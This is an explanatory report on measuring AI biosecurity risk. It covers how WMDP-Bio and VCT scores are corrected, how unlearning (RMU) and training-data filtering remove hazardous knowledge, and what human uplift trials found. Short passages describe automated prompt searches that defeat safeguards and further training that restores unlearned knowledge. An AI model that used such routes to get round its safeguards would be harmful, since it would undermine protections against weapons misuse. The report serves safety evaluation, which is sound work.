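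The tester also has to choose how to combine the runs. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of three attempts will be right 87.5% of the time. Reporting the best of three instead of the average can therefore make an uncertain model look highly capable. Reporting the best score might be appropriate if a user could recognise the right answer, but a novice with three conflicting explanations for a failed experiment may have no way to choose between them.

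The choice of grader is another setting for benchmarks with written answers, such as WCB. Three language models marked WCB for Reflection AI, and versions of all three were also among the 13 models compared, so each helped to mark its own answers. The majority vote limits the effect because one biased grader can't decide a mark alone, but graders from outside the comparison would have been better.

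### Three corrections to the raw score

Guessing inflates scores on WMDP-Bio. For a model that scores 65.5%, the share of answers it knows, after allowing for chance, is

(65.5 − 25) / 75 = 54%

The correction also widens the margin of error. On 1,273 questions, a score of 65.5% has a 95% margin of about 2.6 points in each direction, and dividing by 0.75 raises this to 3.5 points. The correction matters little for the VCT, where guesses are rarely right.

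Refusals lower a raw score. Take an invented model that gets 172 of the VCT's 322 questions right and refuses 40. Its raw and refusal-corrected scores are

172 / 322 = 53%

172 / (322 − 40) = 61%

The first figure counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The second leaves out the refused questions, which in effect assumes that the model would have done equally well on them. Its true score on the whole test would be 53% if it had got all 40 refused questions wrong, and 66% if it had got them all right. Reporting this range is more honest than giving 61% alone.

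Beam's result on WCB is a real example of the same calculation. It answered 37.9% of the questions correctly and refused 4.9%, so its corrected score was 39.8%. The correction moved it from eighth to sixth among the 13 models.

The corrected score becomes unreliable when a model refuses a large share of the questions. If a model refuses 90 out of 100 questions and gets six of the other ten right, its corrected score is 60%, plus or minus about 30 points. SecureBio fades the points on its charts for models that refuse more than a quarter of a test, and adds a warning sign for those that refuse more than 90%.

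What counts as a refusal is not always clear. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of the attempts at one agentic task, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. SecureBio's corrected score for its protein-design test excludes any attempt that contains a refusal statement, even if the model went on to earn marks. This rule is clear, but it can hide help that a user would have received. Reflection AI uses a language model to identify refusals on WCB, and counts only explicit statements of unwillingness.

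If a WMDP score needs correcting for both refusals and chance, the correction for refusals has to come first, because a model gains nothing from chance on questions it refuses. Suppose the model that scored 65.5% now refuses a fifth of the questions, which lowers its raw score to 52.4%. Dividing by 0.8 restores the 65.5%, and correcting for chance then gives 54%, as before. Correcting the 52.4% for chance alone would give 37%, as though the model had lost almost a third of its knowledge.

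Sampling error comes from using a limited number of questions. For a score of 61% on the VCT's 322 questions, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 322) ≈ 5 percentage points

More runs do not reduce this margin, and GPT-6.2 Astra's three-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within it. If the two models had taken separate tests of this size, the lead would have needed to be almost eight points to be statistically significant.

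However, both models took the same test, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Most questions cancel out because both models get them right or both get them wrong. Only the questions on which they differ matter. If the newer model alone is right on *b* questions, the older model alone is right on *c*, and the test has *n* questions, then

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*, with a margin of about 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

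A gain of three points on the VCT is about ten questions. If the newer model correctly answers 15 questions that the older one missed, and misses 5 that the older one answered correctly, the gain is 3.1 points with a margin of error of 2.7, so it is probably real. If those numbers are 45 and 35, the gain is the same but the margin is 5.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The models' total scores are the same in both cases, so the tester needs the results for each question to tell the cases apart. If each model is run several times, the tester can compare their average marks on each question in the same way.

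A lead on one test is also weaker evidence of greater ability when an evaluator has run several. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on some of SecureBio's tests and lower on others, as an evaluator would expect if it and the model it was compared with had similar ability.

### Errors that spoil a result

Most faulty results leave some trace in the saved answers, provided the evaluator looks beyond the total.

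| Error | Effect on the score | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | The model does much better on published questions than on similar ones it can't have seen |
| Refusals counted as ignorance | Too low | The wrong answers include many apologies, blanks or filter messages |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Answers stop midway, tools fail, or the score rises when the model gets more time |
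| Answers from a substitute model | Usually too low | The records show fallbacks, or the score matches that of a weaker model |
| Misread answers | Too low | The software records no answer where the model clearly gave one |
| Text-only subset compared with the full test | Either direction | The two reports give different numbers of questions |

A WMDP-Bio score well below 25% suggests that the model refused many questions or that the software misread its answers. A model that guessed every answer would score between about 23% and 27% in 95% of tests, so a score of 15% almost certainly has one of these causes. A low VCT score cannot be used to detect these problems in the same way, because a model that knows nothing also scores close to zero.

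Contamination is easiest to detect with a holdout set. Without one, an evaluator can reword some questions or reorder the answer options and see whether the score falls. A fall suggests that the model has memorised the published version, because a model that understands the biology should do about as well on the altered questions.

Two errors can also offset each other. Contamination can raise a model's score while refusals lower it, so a model with both problems might get a total close to what everyone expected. That is a good reason to read a sample of the answers even when a score looks plausible.

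Weak elicitation is the hardest of these errors to rule out. If the score rises after a tester doubles the reasoning limit, tries another prompt or fixes a broken tool, the earlier result was too low, but if it stays the same, there may still be a better method that nobody has tried. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, because this can help distinguish a refusal or a poor attempt from a lack of ability. Advice from the developer's staff is also useful because they know the model best, but a company that wants a low score has little reason to help testers raise it.

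It is easy to compare different versions of a test by mistake. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found that AI companies sometimes report the same benchmark, such as the VCT, differently. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues propose a common standard for reporting ChemBio evaluations in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025).

GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model of April 2026, and Beam, a model anyone can download, both scored 52% on the VCT, but they took different versions of it, so the equal scores don't mean that Beam had caught up. GPT-5.5 took the whole of the original test, while Beam took only the text-only part of VCT-v2. That part has just 107 questions, which gives Beam's score a margin of error of more than nine points in each direction. A fair comparison would give both models the same 107 questions, with the same number of runs and the same rule for refusals.

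## Using WMDP to check whether dangerous knowledge has been removed

Li and colleagues designed WMDP to test safeguards as well as models. An evaluator runs it before and after a developer tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. If the removal works, the WMDP-Bio score should fall towards the 25% that guessing would give, while scores on general tests stay about the same. The general tests are needed because a developer could also reach 25% by damaging the model so badly that it guessed on every test.

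Removing knowledge goes further than training a model to refuse, because no wording of a request can bring out knowledge that is really gone.

### How the first method worked

The researchers released WMDP with an unlearning method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which they later revised and renamed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Both versions change a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Each layer works from the previous layer's numbers, so if the method scrambles the numbers for hazardous text in an early layer, the later layers can't process that text properly.

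Training adjusts a model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. RMU's loss has one term for forgetting and one for retaining:

forget loss = average over hazardous texts of (1/*n*) Σₜ ‖*M*(*t*) − *c·u*‖²

retain loss = average over harmless texts of (1/*n*) Σₜ ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖²

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

*n* is the number of tokens in a text, and the sum is over tokens *t*. *M*(*t*) is the activation for that token at one chosen layer of the model during unlearning, and *M*₀(*t*) is the activation at the same layer of the frozen original model. The vector *u* has length 1 and points in a random direction, and *c* sets how far along that direction the target lies. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. The weight *α* sets how much retaining counts compared with forgetting.

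The forget loss is small when the activations for every hazardous token are at the same distant point, so the later layers can no longer distinguish the tokens. The retain loss is small when the activations for harmless text have not changed.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the target *c·u* was (6, 8). A hazardous token at (1, 2) would add 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss, so training would push it towards the target. If a harmless token drifted from (3, 1) to (3, 2), it would add 1 to the retain loss. With *α* at 100, that 1 would be multiplied to 100 in the total loss, so training would mostly avoid the drift. For CUT, Li and colleagues set *α* to 5,000 on Zephyr-7B and to 7 on the larger Yi-34B.

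CUT used keywords for the hazardous topics to set its direction, whereas RMU picks a direction at random. For biology, the hazardous texts were the restricted collection of research papers, and the harmless texts came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also gathered general biology papers to use as harmless texts, but unlearning worked better when the harmless texts were very different from the hazardous ones. Training on similar texts risked teaching the model the hazardous knowledge again.

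### The 2024 results and their cost

The first published results used the original set of 1,520 biology questions, so they differ slightly from the later figures for RMU. The table shows scores before and after CUT. The last three rows come from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
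| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |

CUT was a large advance at the time. It barely affected Zephyr-7B's ability to hold a conversation, while the most effective of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried ruined that ability and left the model's WMDP-Bio score at 43.4%.

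The exception was virology, where Zephyr-7B did no better than guessing on ordinary exam questions after CUT. A nursing student who wanted to know how a virus spreads, or a health worker choosing a test for it, could no longer rely on the model. Because this knowledge is dual use, much of the harm from removing it falls on people who defend against disease. RMU had the same side effect.

This loss barely shows in the overall MMLU score. If all 57 subjects count equally, a fall of 29.5 points in one lowers the average by only about half a point. Evaluators who want to know how much other knowledge a safeguard removes must therefore check the neighbouring subjects separately.

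Li and colleagues suggested giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virology researchers. Specialists would lose less this way, provided the developer can check who they are, but students and most health workers would still get the weaker model. They also argued that biology suits unlearning better than cybersecurity, since some hazardous biology topics, such as the history of weapons programmes, have little defensive use. That may be true of those topics, but CUT removed much more. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss.

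They also tested whether the unlearned models still held the knowledge. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations identified the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for prompts that defeat safeguards succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The search used a single biology question, so it is weak evidence. Further training can restore unlearned knowledge, which is a particular problem for models that anyone can download.

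RMU is still a common point of comparison. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a gentler method, describes RMU as one of the most widely used. The newer method removes only the connection between the model's activations and the next word, whereas RMU moves all hazardous text to a single point. The paper still uses Zephyr-7B for its WMDP-Bio test, with a target score of 25%.

### Filtering the training data

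Instead of applying unlearning to a finished model, a developer can filter hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public study of this approach for biology, compared several models that the team built from scratch. The team came mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

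The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from the WMDP-Bio paper collection. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The second stage used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to select which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

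O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that the term search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5.0% of documents there. They replaced the removed documents, so all the models trained on the same amount of text.

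The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 39.9% with the strong filter and 41.2% with the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related papers, more than ten times as much as safeguards added to a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount of training in absolute terms.

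In a test that included ordinary web pages, the term search caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but these made up only 44% of everything it flagged. Its search terms included "memory B cells", which are part of normal immunity, and "microcephaly", a birth defect. A model trained without such documents may have gaps in medical knowledge that standard tests miss. The weak filter did about as well as the strong one while removing fewer documents, so the classifier seems worth the small extra effort.

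The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of papers in the WMDP-Bio collection, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A different safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented the models from using the supplied information. Like RMU, it disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, though no combination withstood every attack.

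O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding papers to the training data that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain false information. This didn't help, and further training on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at spotting clues in the answer options.

The study has important limits. Its models handle only text, were not trained as chatbots, and were weak even for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. The filter's terms also came from a collection that includes the papers behind the test questions, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test and might remove less of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP leaves out.

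### Filtering at AI companies and in other fields

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a similar experiment at Anthropic. A classifier scored each training document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they measure it from the 25% of guessing:

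(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The calculation is sound, but even the unfiltered model scored low. Corrected for guessing, its score was about 12%, and filtering lowered it to about 8%. Filtering did not significantly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, code and prose.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can perform well on test documents but fail on real ones. Their most accurate classifier relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. With this check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers had compared the classifiers on AI-written documents, which may not resemble those on the internet.

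Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried the more precise approach of filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a footballer's biography includes a paragraph about knee surgery, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole biography, while a token filter can hide just the medical words. Their models were too small for a useful test of dangerous knowledge, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about the same as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

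They also found that the largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but today's leading models are far larger than any in the study.

Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. This is evidence against the worry that filtering will weaken refusals because a model has to understand a dangerous request to recognise and refuse it. Refusals could therefore still serve as a second layer of protection after filtering.

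Some developers also filter the training data for models that work with DNA or protein sequences, but a question test like WMDP can't assess these models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge may persist in such models even after filtering.

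Outsiders have little information about whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues reported that, as of 2025, several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect.

### Answering without seeing the question

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 40% on WMDP-Bio, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. This is partly because a model can beat random guessing on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%.

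To find the affected questions, researchers gave three language models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If their successes had been unrelated, that figure would have been only about 14%, so they were probably using the same clues. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, because the highest-scoring model's training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out.

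O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions to make a "robust" subset of 868. Their own models did much worse on it:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | Share of robust answers known, after allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 24% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 13% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 12% |

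Filtering roughly halved the model's knowledge as measured on the robust questions. On the full set, the filtered models appear to have knowledge of about a fifth of the answers, but some of that apparent knowledge comes from shortcuts.

Removing all 405 questions, however, discards some real evidence of knowledge along with the clues. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, and filtering would have made no difference if models could answer them from clues alone. A model that knows some virology can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four without seeing the question. The robust subset may still contain clues that these three models missed and a stronger model would find.

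Changing the answer format is another way to deal with shortcuts. In a cloze test, the model never sees the options together. The tester adds each possible answer to the question in turn and measures how likely the model finds it:

score of an answer = (1/*m*) Σⱼ log *pⱼ*

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *pⱼ* is the model's probability for token *j* given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by *m* stops long answers from losing just because they have more tokens. If every token has a probability of one half, a two-token answer and a ten-token answer get the same score.

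Some questions make sense only when the answer options are shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions for this reason, leaving 1,076. Their filtered models scored no better than chance on this version.

The same models therefore seem to have a little knowledge when tested on the robust questions and none when tested on the cloze questions. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the results, because the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model both gained only about two points on the robust questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them extra practice on the format. The models' actual level of knowledge probably lies between the two results, because a model can use leftover clues when it sees all four options, while a cloze test can miss faint knowledge that would be enough to recognise the right answer.

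An evaluator would do best to report scores on the full set, for comparison with older results, and on the robust and cloze versions, for a better estimate of what the model knows. Other researchers have begun to use the robust subset. *Bergson* (2026), for example, uses it to help trace which words in the training data gave a model its biosecurity knowledge.

### What a near-chance score proves

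Suppose a model scores 27% on all 1,273 questions after a developer has tried to remove its hazardous knowledge. The 95% margin of error is 2.4 points, so the result is consistent with pure guessing, but also with a true score of 29.4%, which would mean that the model could answer about 6% of the questions, or roughly 75, without guessing. If its scores on general benchmarks haven't dropped and it isn't refusing to answer, the developer can fairly claim that the model can no longer answer most of these questions when asked in this way.

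That doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. A score this close to 25% may even be suspicious, because a model that merely lacked the facts should still pick up some clues in the options. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did so and scored about 40%, while Zephyr-7B, which is about the same size, scored 29.3% after CUT. The two studies used different models and slightly different sets of questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But CUT may have disrupted the model's handling of anything that looked like virology, including the clues, which would also explain why it failed ordinary virology questions. Li and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three of the model's layers.

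Filtering the training data gives better evidence than unlearning that the knowledge is absent, because the model saw little of the relevant text and was slow to learn it later. But filtering is harder to apply, because developers must do it before training and start again if the filter missed something, whereas they can use unlearning on any existing model.

A low WMDP score doesn't show that a model lacks practical skill, because the benchmark's questions are, as Ho and Berg put it, textbook-like. A model could lose the facts in WMDP-Bio and still be good at working out why an experiment failed, especially if its developer tried to preserve its general biology knowledge. O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. measured hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions and their cloze variants, so neither study shows how filtering affects troubleshooting. Running the VCT before and after removal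 would help to measure this effect, at least for models strong enough to score well on it beforehand.

A near-chance score is least informative about a model that can search the web, since the model can look up what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the model would add little. Their argument is reasonable if the model only finds and repeats a page, but less convincing if it can also explain the page and connect it with others.

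## Measuring uplift: trials with people

A benchmark score measures what a model can do by itself. Uplift also depends on what people could do without the model and on how well they use it, so researchers have to measure it in trials where some people get the model and others don't.

### What a fair comparison needs

The groups should differ only in whether they have the model. If people could choose, the most motivated might pick the model and do better because of their motivation. Researchers therefore assign people at random, and whoever scores the results should not know which group produced them. The research nonprofit Active Site took both precautions in its 2025 laboratory trial, the largest public one when the results came out in February 2026. An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants, and staff mixed samples from the two groups before scoring them. No trial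 can hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may still affect how they perform.

The control group needs access to the internet, because anyone planning harm would have it. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so keeping this group from using AI takes some work. Active Site blocked these summaries and chatbots on the participants' laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in its internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding these four people did not change the conclusions.

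Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so a trial also needs a harmless stand-in task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives criteria for choosing one, based on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Above all, the task must stay safe when a beginner does it wrong. It should also be hard enough that few people can do it without a model, since a trial can't detect uplift on a task that everyone can already do. It should resemble something an attacker would need to do, and its result should be measurable with an instrument, so that scoring doesn't depend on an observer's opinion. Finally, it should divide into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous part.

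Tasks that are both hard and realistic are difficult to find. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest choosing a realistic task and making it harder, for example by setting a time limit.

The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on how many of them succeed. If *c* is the success rate with the internet alone and *a* is the rate with a model, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

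*n* = 7.85 × [*c*(1 − *c*) + *a*(1 − *a*)] / (*a* − *c*)²

A trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 430 in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, which is also a doubling. A very hard task therefore leaves plenty of room for uplift, but detecting it can take a much larger trial.

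### Active Site's laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the virus could not multiply by itself.

About four in five participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological subjects, so many of them knew some theory. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use.

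Hong and colleagues assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The *P* value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

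The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped people finish. How much help it could have missed depends on the margin of error:

difference = 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points

margin = 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 7.5 percentage points

The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −9 to +6 percentage points, though the formula for this range is only approximate when so few people succeed. The trial therefore did not rule out the top of the range, where the models would have nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to almost 13%.

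The result did count against the much larger effect that many specialists expected. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with models, a gain of 15 points, which is far above the top of the range. Hong and colleagues had planned for an even larger gain, from 18.8% to 40.4%, so they thought about 75 people in each group would be enough. Because far fewer people succeeded than they had assumed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

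Results for the separate tasks look better for the models:

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group was ahead on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance (*P* = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider and statistically significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the other group. This comparison is less reliable than the one that includes all participants, because people may have dropped out for reasons related to their group.

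Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a person with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the models helped at all was about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main measure, but it uses much more of the data.

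The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that gets more people started on a task will probably also have more people at the next few steps.

The main measure, by contrast, was very sensitive to chance. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have led by 7.8% to 6.6%, so it is too strong to conclude from the trial that AI gives novices no uplift. The results fit a modest benefit better than a large one or none, at least for mid-2025 models.

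### What went wrong at the bench

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have shown the model what had gone wrong.

Between the second week and the last, people who had the models came to think the models helped less, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

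Molecular cloning, the one task where the AI group finished behind, included a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them. Hong and colleagues found that the models often got this step wrong and that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, even though a language model might be expected to help most with this kind of work.

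Rodriguez and colleagues later checked the AI group's notebooks. In the original records, 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 of them had completed the task. That success rate of 21% made poor bench skills look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%.

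The higher figure may overstate the group's practical skill, because the people who planned badly might also have been worse at lab work. It still weakens the argument that the trial proved tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written prompts better, so a repeat of the trial might show more uplift.

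Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a real attempt at harm. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants practised the tasks separately and never had to join them into one project. On the other hand, they had only 156 hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined person could take longer, so the low completion rate does not show the most that novices can learn.

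### The computer-based study

In a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on a computer instead of at a bench. They used eight sets of biology tasks, most of them existing benchmarks such as the VCT. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models so that each person could serve as their own comparison. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most of them did one longer task, either with or without models. The time limit for the longest tasks was 13 hours.

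Novices scored much higher with the models than with the internet alone. The scores were 41.3% and 10.4% on the HPCT, which covers practical work with pathogens of concern, and 27.7% and 5.1% on the VCT. Novices with models also beat the expert averages of 31.0% on the HPCT and 22.2% on the VCT. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did.

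Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but the figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure:

odds ratio = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times as high. The ratio of success rates is close to the odds ratio when success is rare, but the two differ more when success is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the success rate by 1.6 but the odds by 4.

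Models working alone often did better than the people they were helping. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices would have done better on both if they had copied the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. About half of the assisted novices expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Someone who checks an answer without knowing the subject may reject a correct answer or choose the wrong one of two.

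Assisted novices did score higher than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields (27.8% compared with 21.1%). However, this is weak evidence that people improved on the model's performance, because a few participants had found questions from the test online and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

In the same study, about 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. That may go too far, because many of the questions were ordinary enough for a model to answer without restriction, and some participants may have had difficulties they didn't mention. Companies have also added stronger biology classifiers since then.

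### Why both results can be right

The participants in both studies used much the same models, so a difference in model quality can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from how researchers express the results. The table gives three measures of uplift calculated from the published success rates and scores, except for the odds ratio for all eight task sets, which Zhang and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Gain in points | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
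|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| All eight task sets | About 5% | About 17% | About +12 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Cell culture in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The gain in cell culture was about as large in percentage points as the average gain in the computer study. It was much smaller as a ratio because more than half of the internet group could already do the task. A headline that gives only the ratio can therefore make two similar gains look very different.

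A real gap remains for the harder laboratory work, and the difference between the tasks explains much of it. Participants in the computer study could complete a task by copying a correct answer from the model, while those in the laboratory had to understand correct advice, carry it out and notice when something had gone wrong.

VCT questions also include the details needed to answer them, while a novice whose cells have died has to work out which details matter before asking for help, and may leave out the important one. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks therefore overstate how useful a model is to a novice.

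Time is another likely reason, because in eight weeks a person with only a search engine can find much of what a chatbot would have provided in minutes. One part of the computer study supports this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key research paper for a long virology task, the advantage of having a model disappeared. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result needs caution because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it suggests that models save people the most work when the right source is hard to find.

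Which study is the better guide depends on what a person needs to do. The computer study is closer to the situation of someone who needs only a design or a written plan, while Active Site's study is closer to that of someone who has to produce a physical result.

### Smaller and older trials

The Los Alamos pilot took place in a laboratory but had only ten participants, five of whom could use OpenAI's o1. Participants had three days to get harmless bacteria to make a test protein. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group finished, compared with one in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical check confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group.

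With so few people, chance alone would give the AI group a first-attempt lead at least that large about one time in four. Staff also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The pilot is more useful for what the observers saw. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

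Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should describe how models help rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and settings vary too much. Their observations support careful description, but someone deciding how closely to guard a model also needs to know whether it helps one more person in a hundred succeed or one more in three, and measuring that requires a larger comparison.

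In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds (95% range 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet. The success rate this implies for model users depends on the internet group's rate. It would be 34% if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, and 82% if 50% had.

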